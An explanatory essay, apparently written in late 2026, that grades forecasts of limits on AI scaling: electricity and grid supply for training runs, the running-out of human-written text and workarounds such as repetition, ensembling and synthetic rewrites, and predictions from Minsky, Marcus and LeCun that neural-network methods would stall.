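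Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would exceed GPT-4 in compute by about as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. It would also match the existing trend almost exactly, since the largest runs of 2024 used about $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and six years of fourfold annual growth multiplies that by about 4,000. Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint and chips the second. It thought power might be easier to expand than chip production, because the energy industry is less concentrated and has added 100 gigawatts before.

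The power needed for such a run takes only a few steps to estimate. Meta trained Llama 3.1, its largest model at the time, on 16,000 H100 chips. With cooling and other equipment each chip needed 1,700 watts, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power it would need:

- chips would do four times as much work per watt, if they kept improving by 28% a year;
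- 8-bit numbers would replace 16-bit ones, which doubles the work per watt again;
- runs would last three times as long, if they kept lengthening by 20% a year.

Together these give a factor of 24:

$$\frac{5000}{4 \times 2 \times 3} \times 27 \text{ MW} \approx 200 \times 27 \text{ MW} \approx 6 \text{ GW}$$

The third change spreads the same energy over more days, so the training run would take about seven months instead of the 72 days Llama 3.1 took. If developers don't want to wait that long, the run needs about 17 gigawatts.

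Epoch AI estimated that US data centres had about 40 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 and used about half of it on average. At 15% growth a year, capacity would reach 90 gigawatts in 2030. Other computing would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of that and use 80% of its share for one training run, or about 8 gigawatts. That is enough for the 6-gigawatt run, but less than half of what the shorter run would need.

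### The estimate against 2026

Epoch AI's growth rates for data centres look about right so far. It assumed 15% annual growth for all US data centres, and data centre electricity consumption worldwide grew 17% in 2025. Its figures imply that US AI capacity would grow 47% a year, and the IEA reports that electricity use at AI-focused data centres worldwide grew 50% in 2025. The US has about half of the world's data centre capacity, so its data centres drew roughly 28 gigawatts on average that year. If that was still half of their capacity, US capacity was about 55 gigawatts, somewhat more than the 46 gigawatts that Epoch AI's growth rate gives for 2025.

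The estimate was much too cautious about the leading companies. Epoch AI's central figure for the largest company's AI capacity in 2030 was 10 gigawatts, a third of the 30 gigawatts. OpenAI expects to pass that level in 2027. Even if some of its capacity is abroad and the date slips by a year, OpenAI would reach 10 gigawatts well before 2030.

Individual sites are also ahead of the required pace. The power behind a leading training run has to grow about 2.5-fold a year to get from 27 megawatts to 6 gigawatts in six years, which would put it at some 230 megawatts in late 2026. The largest data centres have nearly a gigawatt, about four times as much, though companies don't have to use a whole site for one run.

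Epoch AI's claim that power would be the first limit is more doubtful. If power had been the tightest constraint in 2026, AI companies would have had little use for more chips, and they wouldn't have bid up memory prices as they did. Some buyers may have been stockpiling chips for sites that didn't have power yet, but memory was probably scarcer. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last at least until the end of 2027. However, Epoch AI's forecast was about 2030, and new memory factories should be open by then, so power may still become the tighter limit.

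### Ways around the grid

Developers can afford to pay a lot for power because a power plant costs much less than the data centre it supplies. At the prices in Epoch AI's study, a gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt to build, or $0.9 billion for a gigawatt, compared with about $38 billion for the data centre. Even at several times the normal price, the plant would be a small part of the total cost, and leaving a finished data centre idle for lack of power would waste far more money.

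Many developers have therefore decided to generate electricity on site, mostly with gas. An off-grid data centre needs spare generators because it can't draw on other power plants when one of its own fails. It also has to cope with sudden changes in demand. According to the IEA, the load of an AI data centre can repeatedly swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that such a site needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of generating capacity for every gigawatt of demand.

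The extra capacity matters more for turbine supply than for the budget. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, and a new order can take about five years to arrive. Developers who turn to on-site gas to avoid waiting for a grid connection may have to wait for a turbine instead, and the IEA doubts that on-site gas is faster at scale. Satellite images showed that only about a fifth of the planned American projects had begun clearing land or building. The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. All the world's data centres would draw about 110 gigawatts on average by then, so on-site gas would usefully add to grid supply but could not replace it.

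Nuclear power has been slower. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) lists deals by Google for small reactors and by Microsoft for power from Three Mile Island. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 megawatts from a plant next to its campus in Pennsylvania, but two utilities tried to limit it to 300, arguing that the deal let Amazon avoid its share of grid costs.

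Flexible demand makes better use of the existing grid. Utilities must build for the hours of highest demand, so they have spare capacity most of the time. A data centre that agrees to cut its use or run on batteries during those hours can be connected before the utility builds new lines. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that over 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting in connection queues worldwide, and that flexible connections and better grid technology could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts to connect in the near term. Those totals include wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres. The IEA also expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030, which they need anyway to smooth their own load.

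A company can also spread a training run across several regions, so that no single grid has to supply all the power. The sites then have to exchange weight updates after every batch, as chips within one site do. Epoch AI considered data centres across the US connected by an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre. A signal would take about 55 milliseconds to travel round the loop, and each exchange would take two trips, so a 300-day run would have time for about 240 million exchanges. With batches of 60 million tokens, that is enough for $6 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP.

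When a training run is split across data centres, the volume of data they must exchange is a tighter limit than the distance between them. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, a single network switch that moves 51 terabits a second would need about five seconds per exchange, which would limit the run to $3 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. Epoch AI expected connections 80 to 400 times faster by 2030, which would raise the limit to at least $3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP. Google reportedly trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023. Serving users is easier to spread out than training, because separate copies of a model don't need to exchange weight updates.

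### What remains scarce

In 2024, Epoch AI warned that new transmission lines typically took about ten years, new power plants in the US waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and transformers could take two years to arrive. The wait for transformers is now two to three years. These delays are hard to shorten with money alone because they depend on permits, engineering studies and a few specialised factories.

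The queues also make the shortage look worse than it is. By January 2026, large users had asked to connect more than 230 gigawatts to the Texas grid, nearly four times as much as 13 months earlier. The most Texas has ever used at one time is 85 gigawatts. Developers often apply in several places and build in one, so the requests are not a reliable measure of future demand. But the grid operator still has to study them, which delays the serious ones.

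Communities have also become less willing to accept data centres. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about them, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Majorities sided against the industry in nearly all of these votes, and its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Epoch AI's study had covered political obstacles to power plants, transmission lines and gas pipelines, but gave little space to the possibility that people would reject the data centres themselves.

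A town can stop a data centre project by voting against it, but the developer can usually try another town. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion, yet data centre electricity use still grew faster than it had the year before. Local opposition would limit data centre growth nationally if whole states restricted data centres, or if the opposition spread to most places with good grid connections. The November results make that more likely than it looked in 2024.

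### Delayed sites and national limits

Electricity is much scarcer in some regions than it is worldwide. Data centres used 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, but 20 to 30% in some of the regions where they cluster. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports an IEA forecast that world consumption will rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030. That is an increase of about 1,100 TWh a year, more than twice what all data centres used in 2025.

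| Claim | Input grade | Output grade |
|---|---|---|
| Slow grid connections and equipment hold up individual sites | Real | Circumvented |
| Total US supply stops AI's power use from growing quickly by the end of 2026 | Delayed | Delayed |
| US power is the first limit on training runs by 2030 (Epoch AI) | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| World electricity supply holds back AI by 2030 | Not yet due, and unlikely | Not yet due, and unlikely |

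Huber and Mills, and Andrae and Edler, forecast electricity demand without claiming that AI would slow, so assessing their forecasts only requires measuring how far off they were.

The IEA's projection of data centres' electricity use in 2030 has changed little. It was 945 TWh in April 2025 and 950 TWh a year later. In November 2026 the IEA raised it to 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies (Asianet Newsable, 2026, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). The IEA warned that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and that developers won't build all of them.

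These totals represent a doubling, but they imply that AI's growth will slow markedly. In the 950 TWh projection, electricity use at AI-focused data centres triples between 2025 and 2030, which is about 25% a year, half the growth rate of 2025. If chips' performance per watt keeps improving by 28% a year, AI compute would grow about 1.6-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for 2025 by the same calculation. The IEA attributes the near-term limits to chips and memory as well as power, so if growth does slow, anyone grading bottleneck predictions will have to work out how much of the slowdown was due to electricity.

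## Running out of human-written text

Several forecasters have expected AI developers to run out of human-written text, because developers have more than doubled the size of their training sets every year while the world's stock of public writing grows slowly. A company that is short of electricity or memory can pay someone to build a power plant or a factory, but it can't pay people to write as much text as the internet already holds.

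### The 2022 forecast and its revision

Epoch AI made the best-known of these forecasts in November 2022. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that developers would use up the stock of high-quality English text before 2026, low-quality text between 2030 and 2050, and images between 2030 and 2060. Its two methods of projecting demand gave median dates in early and mid-2024 for high-quality text.

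They were much more cautious about the consequences. They called it unrealistic to assume that trends would continue and that nobody would find better ways to learn from limited data. After polling the team, they gave a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

The group revised its answer in June 2024, when *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The paper gave an 80% chance that developers would be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

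The estimate of supply starts with Google's index, which holds about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index holds some 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that lets each figure vary gives 510 trillion. Experiments with filters suggested that developers could use only 10 to 40% of web text without losing much quality, and a fifth of 510 trillion leaves about 100 trillion usable tokens. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which Villalobos and colleagues thought could be as useful as having three to five times as much text.

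The figure of 300 trillion tokens represents roughly 100 trillion tokens of decent text, each counted about three times. Anyone who says that developers can stretch the 300 trillion by repeating it is therefore counting the repetition twice.

The group estimated demand by averaging two projections. One started from the largest training sets of the time, around 10 trillion tokens, and assumed they would keep growing 2.4-fold a year. The other used a forecast of training compute to calculate how much text a run of that size would need under Hoffmann and colleagues' recipe. The two roughly agree until about 2030.

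The forecast has changed since 2022 almost entirely because the estimated supply of text grew. The first estimate was about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, with half assumed to come from the web and half from curated collections such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web text could work better for training than the curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models learn well from repeated text raised it by another factor of two to five.

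In total, the stock grew about 30-fold, but the median date moved by only four years. This matches the crossing formula, by which a 30-fold larger stock lasts another 4.1 years if demand grows 2.4-fold a year and supply grows 5%.

### "Peak data"

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, told the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2024 that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". According to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, he argued that compute keeps growing but data doesn't, because "we have but one internet". He compared data to a fossil fuel. He also said, "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more" (Nieman Lab, 2024).

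A month later, Elon Musk went further, saying that AI training had exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" and had done so "basically last year" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*).

Neither Musk nor Sutskever gave any figures. The largest training sets that developers had disclosed by then had about 15 trillion tokens, while the public web had roughly 100 trillion tokens of usable text. Musk's claim was therefore probably premature, unless he meant only the best books and papers. Sutskever was nearly right if he meant that the stock had stopped growing, since the usual estimate is that web text grows about 3% a year. He expected agents and synthetic data (text written by models) to come next, and didn't say that AI would stop improving.

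In 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that a lack of data would halt scaling at 10%.

Text can also become scarce because its owners restrict access to it. Nature reported in December 2024 that website owners had restricted crawlers' access to 20 to 33% of the tokens in the best and most used web sources, up from less than 3% a year earlier. If developers lost a third of the whole stock of text, training datasets would match the remaining stock in size about six months sooner. Private messages and closed social networks hold perhaps another two quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues estimated that even full access to them would delay that point by only a year and a half. Full access is also unlikely, because using private messages would violate people's privacy and rival companies control different parts of this text.

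One option considered was paying people to write new text. Ten million people typing all day could produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. The AI industry now spends more than that each year on hardware, but most of what people wrote at that speed might be poor.

People disagree widely about how much images and video could help. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calculated that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through the eyes as a language model gets from $10^{13}$ tokens of text. Villalobos and colleagues count a second of video as about 30 tokens. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for some 60 million seconds has seen about 2 billion tokens, or one five-thousandth of the model's total. The two methods differ by a factor of more than 200,000, so the value of a second of video to a language model is still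 very uncertain.

### Working out the crossing date

The compute at which text runs out depends on how many tokens developers use for each parameter. If a model has $N$ parameters, its developers use $D$ tokens and the ratio is $r$, then $N = D/r$. Training compute is $6ND$, so

$$C = \frac{6D^2}{r}$$

A stock of 300 trillion tokens and the standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter give $2.7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. Villalobos and colleagues calculated $5 \times 10^{28}$ because they expected the stock to grow to about 400 trillion tokens by the crossing date.

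Developers often train at a higher ratio of tokens to parameters, which is called overtraining, because a smaller model trained on more text takes less compute to run, though more to train to a given quality. Meta used about 200 tokens per parameter for its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. At a ratio of 100, a training run of only $5.4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP would use all 300 trillion tokens.

If the largest runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4's $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in July 2025, they will reach the first limit about two and a half years after that date and the second about one and a half years after it. The table shows how other assumptions change the date.

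| Assumption | Compute when text runs out (FLOP) | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per parameter | $2.7 \times 10^{28}$ | Early 2028 |
| 100 tokens per parameter | $5.4 \times 10^{27}$ | Early 2027 |
| 20 tokens per parameter, half the compute spent outside pretraining | $5.4 \times 10^{28}$ | Mid-2028 |
| 20 tokens per parameter, compute growing only threefold a year | $2.7 \times 10^{28}$ | Early 2029 |
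| Sparse model, 160 tokens per active parameter | $3.4 \times 10^{27}$ | Autumn 2026 |

Using compute outside pretraining delays the point when demand for human-written text exceeds the supply, because reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute and little human text. But each halving of pretraining's share of compute adds only about five months, and the delay stops growing if the share stops falling.

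Sparse models bring the crossing forward. Their training compute depends only on the parameters active for each token, but the inactive ones also need training data, so the best ratio of tokens to active parameters is higher than for an ordinary model. The last row shows an extreme case, in which a model uses an eighth of its parameters at a time and needs 20 tokens for every parameter, or 160 for every active one. The true ratio is probably between 20 and 160. *Slowdown After 2028*, a blog post that warns of a "data wall" for sparse models, predicts that natural text will run out around 2029.

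A leading training run of about $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, the size the fivefold trend implies for December 2026, would need roughly 130 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter and 290 trillion at 100. Depending on the ratio, the companies training the best models could be well below the limit or almost at it.

### Repeating the same text

Training a bigger model on the same text helps only up to a point. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the most developers can gain this way is equivalent to increasing compute about a hundredfold with unlimited text. Getting close to that limit would take far more than a hundredfold increase in compute, so developers have good reason to look for methods that need less.

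The simplest workaround is to train on the same text again. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion different tokens, and an identical model on four passes over 44 billion tokens. The second model's error was only 0.5% higher.

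They replaced the number of tokens in the scaling law with an effective number:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the number of different tokens, $R$ is the number of extra passes after the first, and $R^{*}$ is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes over the same text are then worth 3.7 passes over new text, 16 are worth about 10.5, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.

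Later work suggests that this formula overestimates the value of extra passes. It implies that they can never hurt, but Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that after too many passes, a model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen this, but they left out most of the runs where it happened when they fitted the formula.

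*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) found that $R^{*}$ isn't constant either, but falls as models get bigger and as the text per parameter increases. At 20 tokens per parameter, the paper's fitted formula gives an $R^{*}$ of about 2 for a model with 3 billion parameters and less than 0.2 for one with a trillion. On that estimate, a trillion-parameter model could never gain more from repeating its text than from adding 20% new text, and the 300 trillion tokens in Epoch AI's forecast would shrink to little more than 100 trillion.

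There are reasons to doubt such a steep fall. The largest model Qin and colleagues trained had 600 million parameters, so applying their formula to a trillion parameters means extrapolating more than a thousandfold. For Muennighoff and colleagues' pair of 8.7-billion-parameter models, the newer formula predicts that repetition would raise the error by about 2%, four times the increase they measured. The two groups used different text, so the comparison isn't exact, but the newer formula may be too pessimistic about large models.

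### Regularisation and ensembles

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get if text were limited but compute were unlimited. They trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, the largest model did worse than one with 600 million parameters.

The first remedy was stronger weight decay, which keeps pulling a model's weights towards zero during training and so makes memorising harder. The best setting was about 30 times the standard one. With that setting, the error always fell as models got bigger, approaching a limit of 3.43.

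They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. Each model starts from different random weights and learns somewhat different patterns, so the average is better than any single model. As they added more models of 300 million parameters each, the error approached 3.27, well below what one enormous model could reach. Larger ensembles of larger models matched the best result the usual recipe could reach with 5.17 times as much text.

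Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one of them, but developers can train a single model to imitate the ensemble and run that instead. Kim and colleagues did this with a 300-million-parameter model and kept 83% of the benefit.

Two later papers improved on these results. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) saved many versions of a model during training, trained each version to learn from the one before, and combined them with weights chosen on separate text. With 1.8 billion parameters and 100 million tokens, it reported using text about 12.9 times as efficiently as a standard recipe. An ordinary ensemble had already achieved about 10 times, so most of the gain came from ensembling. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier recipe for repeated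 text did best at $10^{19}$ FLOP and got worse with more compute. Tuning the settings to each model's size and the number of passes through the text, and using ensembles, gave steady improvements up to at least $10^{20}$ FLOP.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) proposes switching from ordinary language models, which always predict the next token, to diffusion language models, which learn to fill in gaps anywhere in a text. Each new pass over the same text can then give the model different gaps to fill.

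### Rewritten text

Developers can also have a language model rewrite each document, for example as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. This gives the model being trained roughly the same facts in new words.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues tested this in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), again using 200 million tokens and a model with 300 million parameters. Adding 32 rewrites of every document helped as much as having 1.48 times as much original text, and further rewrites would probably have added little. Combining everything derived from one document into a single long text worked better. Joining the rewrites end to end raised that figure to 1.64, and inserting written explanations between the parts of the original raised it to 1.80.

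Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did the rewriting, and it had been trained on trillions of tokens that were not in the small model's training data. Some of the gain may therefore have come from information Llama added rather than from the rewording. A company building the best model in the world would have no better model to supply that information.

In one experiment, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage (*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*). They trained a model on 5 billion tokens of web text, had it rewrite that text, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original text and the rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new model beat the best one trained on the original text alone. For the 3-billion-parameter model, repeating the original text without rewrites increased the error after three passes.

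Rewrites by a model trained on more compute still helped when natural text was plentiful. The best share of rewritten text rose from under 10% for runs of $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP to 32% at $10^{22}$. For maths and code it rose to 100%, probably because the rewriter had learned from better maths and code than the natural text contained.

By one calculation, rewriting a token with a model the same size as the one being trained takes about two thirds as much compute as training on that token.

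Qin and colleagues are less optimistic. Their formula implies that paraphrasing stops helping at around 7 billion parameters, or once developers have four times the standard amount of text. But they used the same small 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter throughout and extrapolated from models smaller than that. Roberts and colleagues let the rewriter grow with the model, which is closer to what a large company would do. Neither group trained a 7-billion-parameter model on limited text, so the disagreement is unresolved.

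The next table converts the gains into time, assuming that they hold for the largest models and that the need for text grows about 2.2-fold a year, the square root of the yearly growth in compute.

| Method | Text in the experiment | Reported gain | Delay in the crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes | 44 billion tokens | About 3.7× | None, as the 300 trillion already includes repetition |
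| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 200 million tokens | 5.17× | About 2 years |
| Many saved versions of a model | 100 million tokens | 12.9× | Up to about 3 years |
| 32 rewrites per document | 200 million tokens | 1.48× | About 6 months |
| Long documents with added explanations | 200 million tokens | 1.80× | About 9 months |

The delays can't simply be added, because the methods overlap and the 12.9-fold gain partly reflects the benefits of repetition. However, Kim and colleagues found that rewriting and ensembling work well together.

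### Model collapse

Some researchers feared that training on synthetic text would make models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues further trained a small language model from Meta, with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They had it write replacements for all the articles, trained the next model on those replacements, and repeated this for several generations. The later models did worse on real articles and sometimes produced nonsense.

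They called this model collapse. Rare things disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every million sentences, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. If none does, a model that learns only from those sentences cannot learn the fact. Each generation loses a little more, until in the extreme case the model always produces the same thing.

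Shumailov and colleagues also ran a version that kept a random 10% of the original text in every generation, and performance got only slightly worse.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that the experiment was unrealistic because nobody deletes the old internet when new text appears. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. When the stories generated by each generation of models replaced the previous ones, the error kept rising. When the new stories were added to the old, the error stayed level or fell. The amount of text didn't explain the difference, because models trained on an equally large set of only synthetic stories were still worse.

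They also proved a version of this for a much simpler model that fits straight lines. If new data replace the old, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, generation $i$ adds an error proportional to $1/i^2$, because its data are an ever smaller part of the whole. The sum of those terms never exceeds about 1.64.

This is a good answer to the fear of runaway collapse, but it doesn't show that synthetic text is useful. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, and in a similar experiment with images the error gradually rose. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that accumulating too much synthetic data produces a worse model than training on the real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result in which collapse persists even when developers mix in real data, and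 suggests that they may need fresh real data in each round. However, *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) notes later analyses in which collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be weaker in realistic training.

The collapse experiments also did not filter out bad text before training the next model, as a developer can. Filtering works best where a program can check the answer. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that solves geometry problems, learned from 100 million synthetic examples and no human demonstrations. Essays and advice have no such check, so it is harder to know which synthetic text to keep.

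### The forecasts in December 2026

Epoch AI's 2022 forecast was right about demand. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so training sets passed the estimated 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text in about the year that Epoch AI had predicted. Training sets kept growing because filtered web text was good enough to train on.

| Forecast | Input grade | Output grade |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022: high-quality text runs out before 2026 | Circumvented; the effective stock was about 30 times larger | – |
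| Sutskever, 2024: data has peaked and run out | Delayed | – |
| Musk, 2025: AI training used up all human knowledge in 2024 | Delayed | – |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2024: developers use the full stock between 2026 and 2032 | Not yet due | – |
| A text shortage slows AI progress by the end of 2026 | Delayed | Delayed, or circumvented if developers have already run short |

The last row has two possible output grades because AI progress clearly hasn't slowed, but outsiders can't see how much text the leading companies have left. Either they still have plenty and the shortage hasn't arrived, or they ran short in 2025 and have already found a way around it, most likely through reinforcement learning and synthetic text. OpenAI told Nature in 2024 that it used public data, partnerships for non-public data, synthetic data and "data from AI trainers", but didn't say how much of each. A company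 would buy and generate text in a shortage, but it would also do so if the extra text simply made its models better.

The published experiments are too small to show how well the substitutes work for the largest models. The ensemble studies used 100 to 200 million tokens, about a millionth of what a leading run may now need. Roberts and colleagues' largest run used $10^{22}$ FLOP, about 1/500,000 of the estimated compute of a leading run today. Qin and colleagues found that repeated and paraphrased text becomes less valuable as models grow, but Roberts and colleagues found that the best share of rewritten text increases with compute. The crossing could arrive before 2028 if the first trend continues, but if the second does, developers may be able to keep getting more out of the same text for years.

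## Forecasts that the methods themselves would stall

Analysts can compare the supply of text, chips and power plants with demand, but they can't count the useful ideas that AI researchers haven't had yet. To be testable, a forecast that the methods will stall has to specify something the method can't achieve, such as a task, a score or a rate of improvement. It also has to define the method, which is hard because what a term like "deep learning" covers changes over time. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. In 2012 that mostly meant classifiers for images and speech, and today it includes agents that write programs, run them and fix the errors. When a system with a new recipe does what someone said deep learning couldn't do, people can argue for years about whether the system still counts as deep learning.

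These forecasts are about a method instead of an input, so the input grade shows whether the method failed at the named task, or stopped improving, as forecast. The output grade works as before.

### Perceptrons

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. A simple rule adjusts the weights after each mistake.

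Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that such a machine can't learn some very simple things. The best-known example is XOR, or "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The four possible cases require

$$0 \le \theta, \qquad w_1 > \theta, \qquad w_2 > \theta, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$$

Adding the second and third conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Since $\theta$ can't be negative, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, so $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so longer training can't help.

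Two extra units between the inputs and the output solve the problem. One outputs 1 if at least one input is on, the other outputs 1 if both are on, and the final unit subtracts the second from the first. People had known since the 1940s that layered networks could compute such functions, but they lacked a good way to train the units in the middle. A threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change to a weight usually has no effect and doesn't show which way to adjust it. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a solution that others had derived earlier. They replaced the jump with a smooth curve and worked backwards from the error to find how much each weight had contributed to it, a method developers still use to train language models.

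Minsky and Papert's 1969 theorem still holds, but it didn't cover deeper networks, and they were wrong about those. They described their view as "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and invited researchers to confirm or reject it. Many readers misremembered this judgment as part of the proof.

Researchers took 17 years to get past this limit, which would have seemed insurmountable to anyone funding neural networks in 1970. The book may have delayed progress by discouraging researchers and funders, though historians disagree about how much. A forecast that a method will fail can help cause the failure, whereas a forecast of a power shortage tends to make people build power plants.

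### Marcus and the wall

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, listed ten limits of deep learning in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). Among other things, he argued that it needed too much data, transferred poorly to new situations, struggled with open-ended inference and couldn't be fully trusted. He thought it might be approaching a wall and that researchers would have to combine it with other techniques, especially explicit symbol manipulation, to reach general intelligence.

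Most of the ten limits are matters of degree, so they are hard to grade. But Marcus also proposed challenges that he thought would push the field beyond standard deep learning, including an American eighth-grade science exam, for pupils of about 13. The next year the Allen Institute for AI reported that its Aristo system, which relied heavily on language models, had scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams. The best entry in a 2016 competition had scored below 60%.

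In his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022, Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws measure how well a model predicts the next word, not how well it understands, and that the laws might stop holding. He suggested that developers might already be reaching diminishing returns. GPT-4 came out a year later and was far better than its predecessors, so he was wrong about diminishing returns in 2022.

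The essay opened with a forecast that was too optimistic about deep learning. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2022, Marcus pointed out, AI hadn't replaced a single one.

Marcus made a much better forecast two months after the essay, when he offered Elon Musk a bet. He named five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

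1. watch a film and accurately explain what is going on;
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about it;
3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
5. convert arbitrary mathematical proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check.

These forecasts are specific and have a date. The fifth already looks wrong, given what models did in mathematics in 2026, and the one about the kitchen looks most likely to hold.

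### Errors that compound

In a debate at New York University in March 2023, Yann LeCun argued that language models have a flaw that more training can't remove. They write one token at a time, and each token has some chance $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer 0.004% of the time. To get 90% of its 10,000-token answers right, a model could make only about one error per 95,000 tokens. LeCun thought the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign, and predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use such models. He preferred systems that plan by predicting the consequences of their actions.

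The algebra is correct, but it needs two assumptions. The first is independence, meaning that every token carries the same risk of error, whatever came before it. In practice most tokens are easy, and the difficulty is concentrated in a few decisions. If a 1,000-token answer contains 20 such decisions with a 1% risk each, it comes out right 82% of the time.

The second assumption is that a model can never recover from a mistake. Suppose instead that it notices and repairs an existing error with probability $r$ at each step. The chance of being on the right track then settles at

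$$\frac{r}{e + r}$$

If $e$ is 1% and $r$ is 10%, that is 91% for an answer of any length. Whether long answers are likely to fail therefore depends on $r$, which LeCun's formula sets to zero. This was close to true in early 2023, because models seldom corrected their mistakes.

### The disappointments of November 2024

In late 2024, reports of disappointing results emerged from inside the AI companies. On 9 November The Information reported that OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees thought it was not reliably better at programming. Bloomberg added that Google's next Gemini model had fallen short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's largest Claude model had been delayed. Marcus said the reports confirmed his view. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that "there is no wall".

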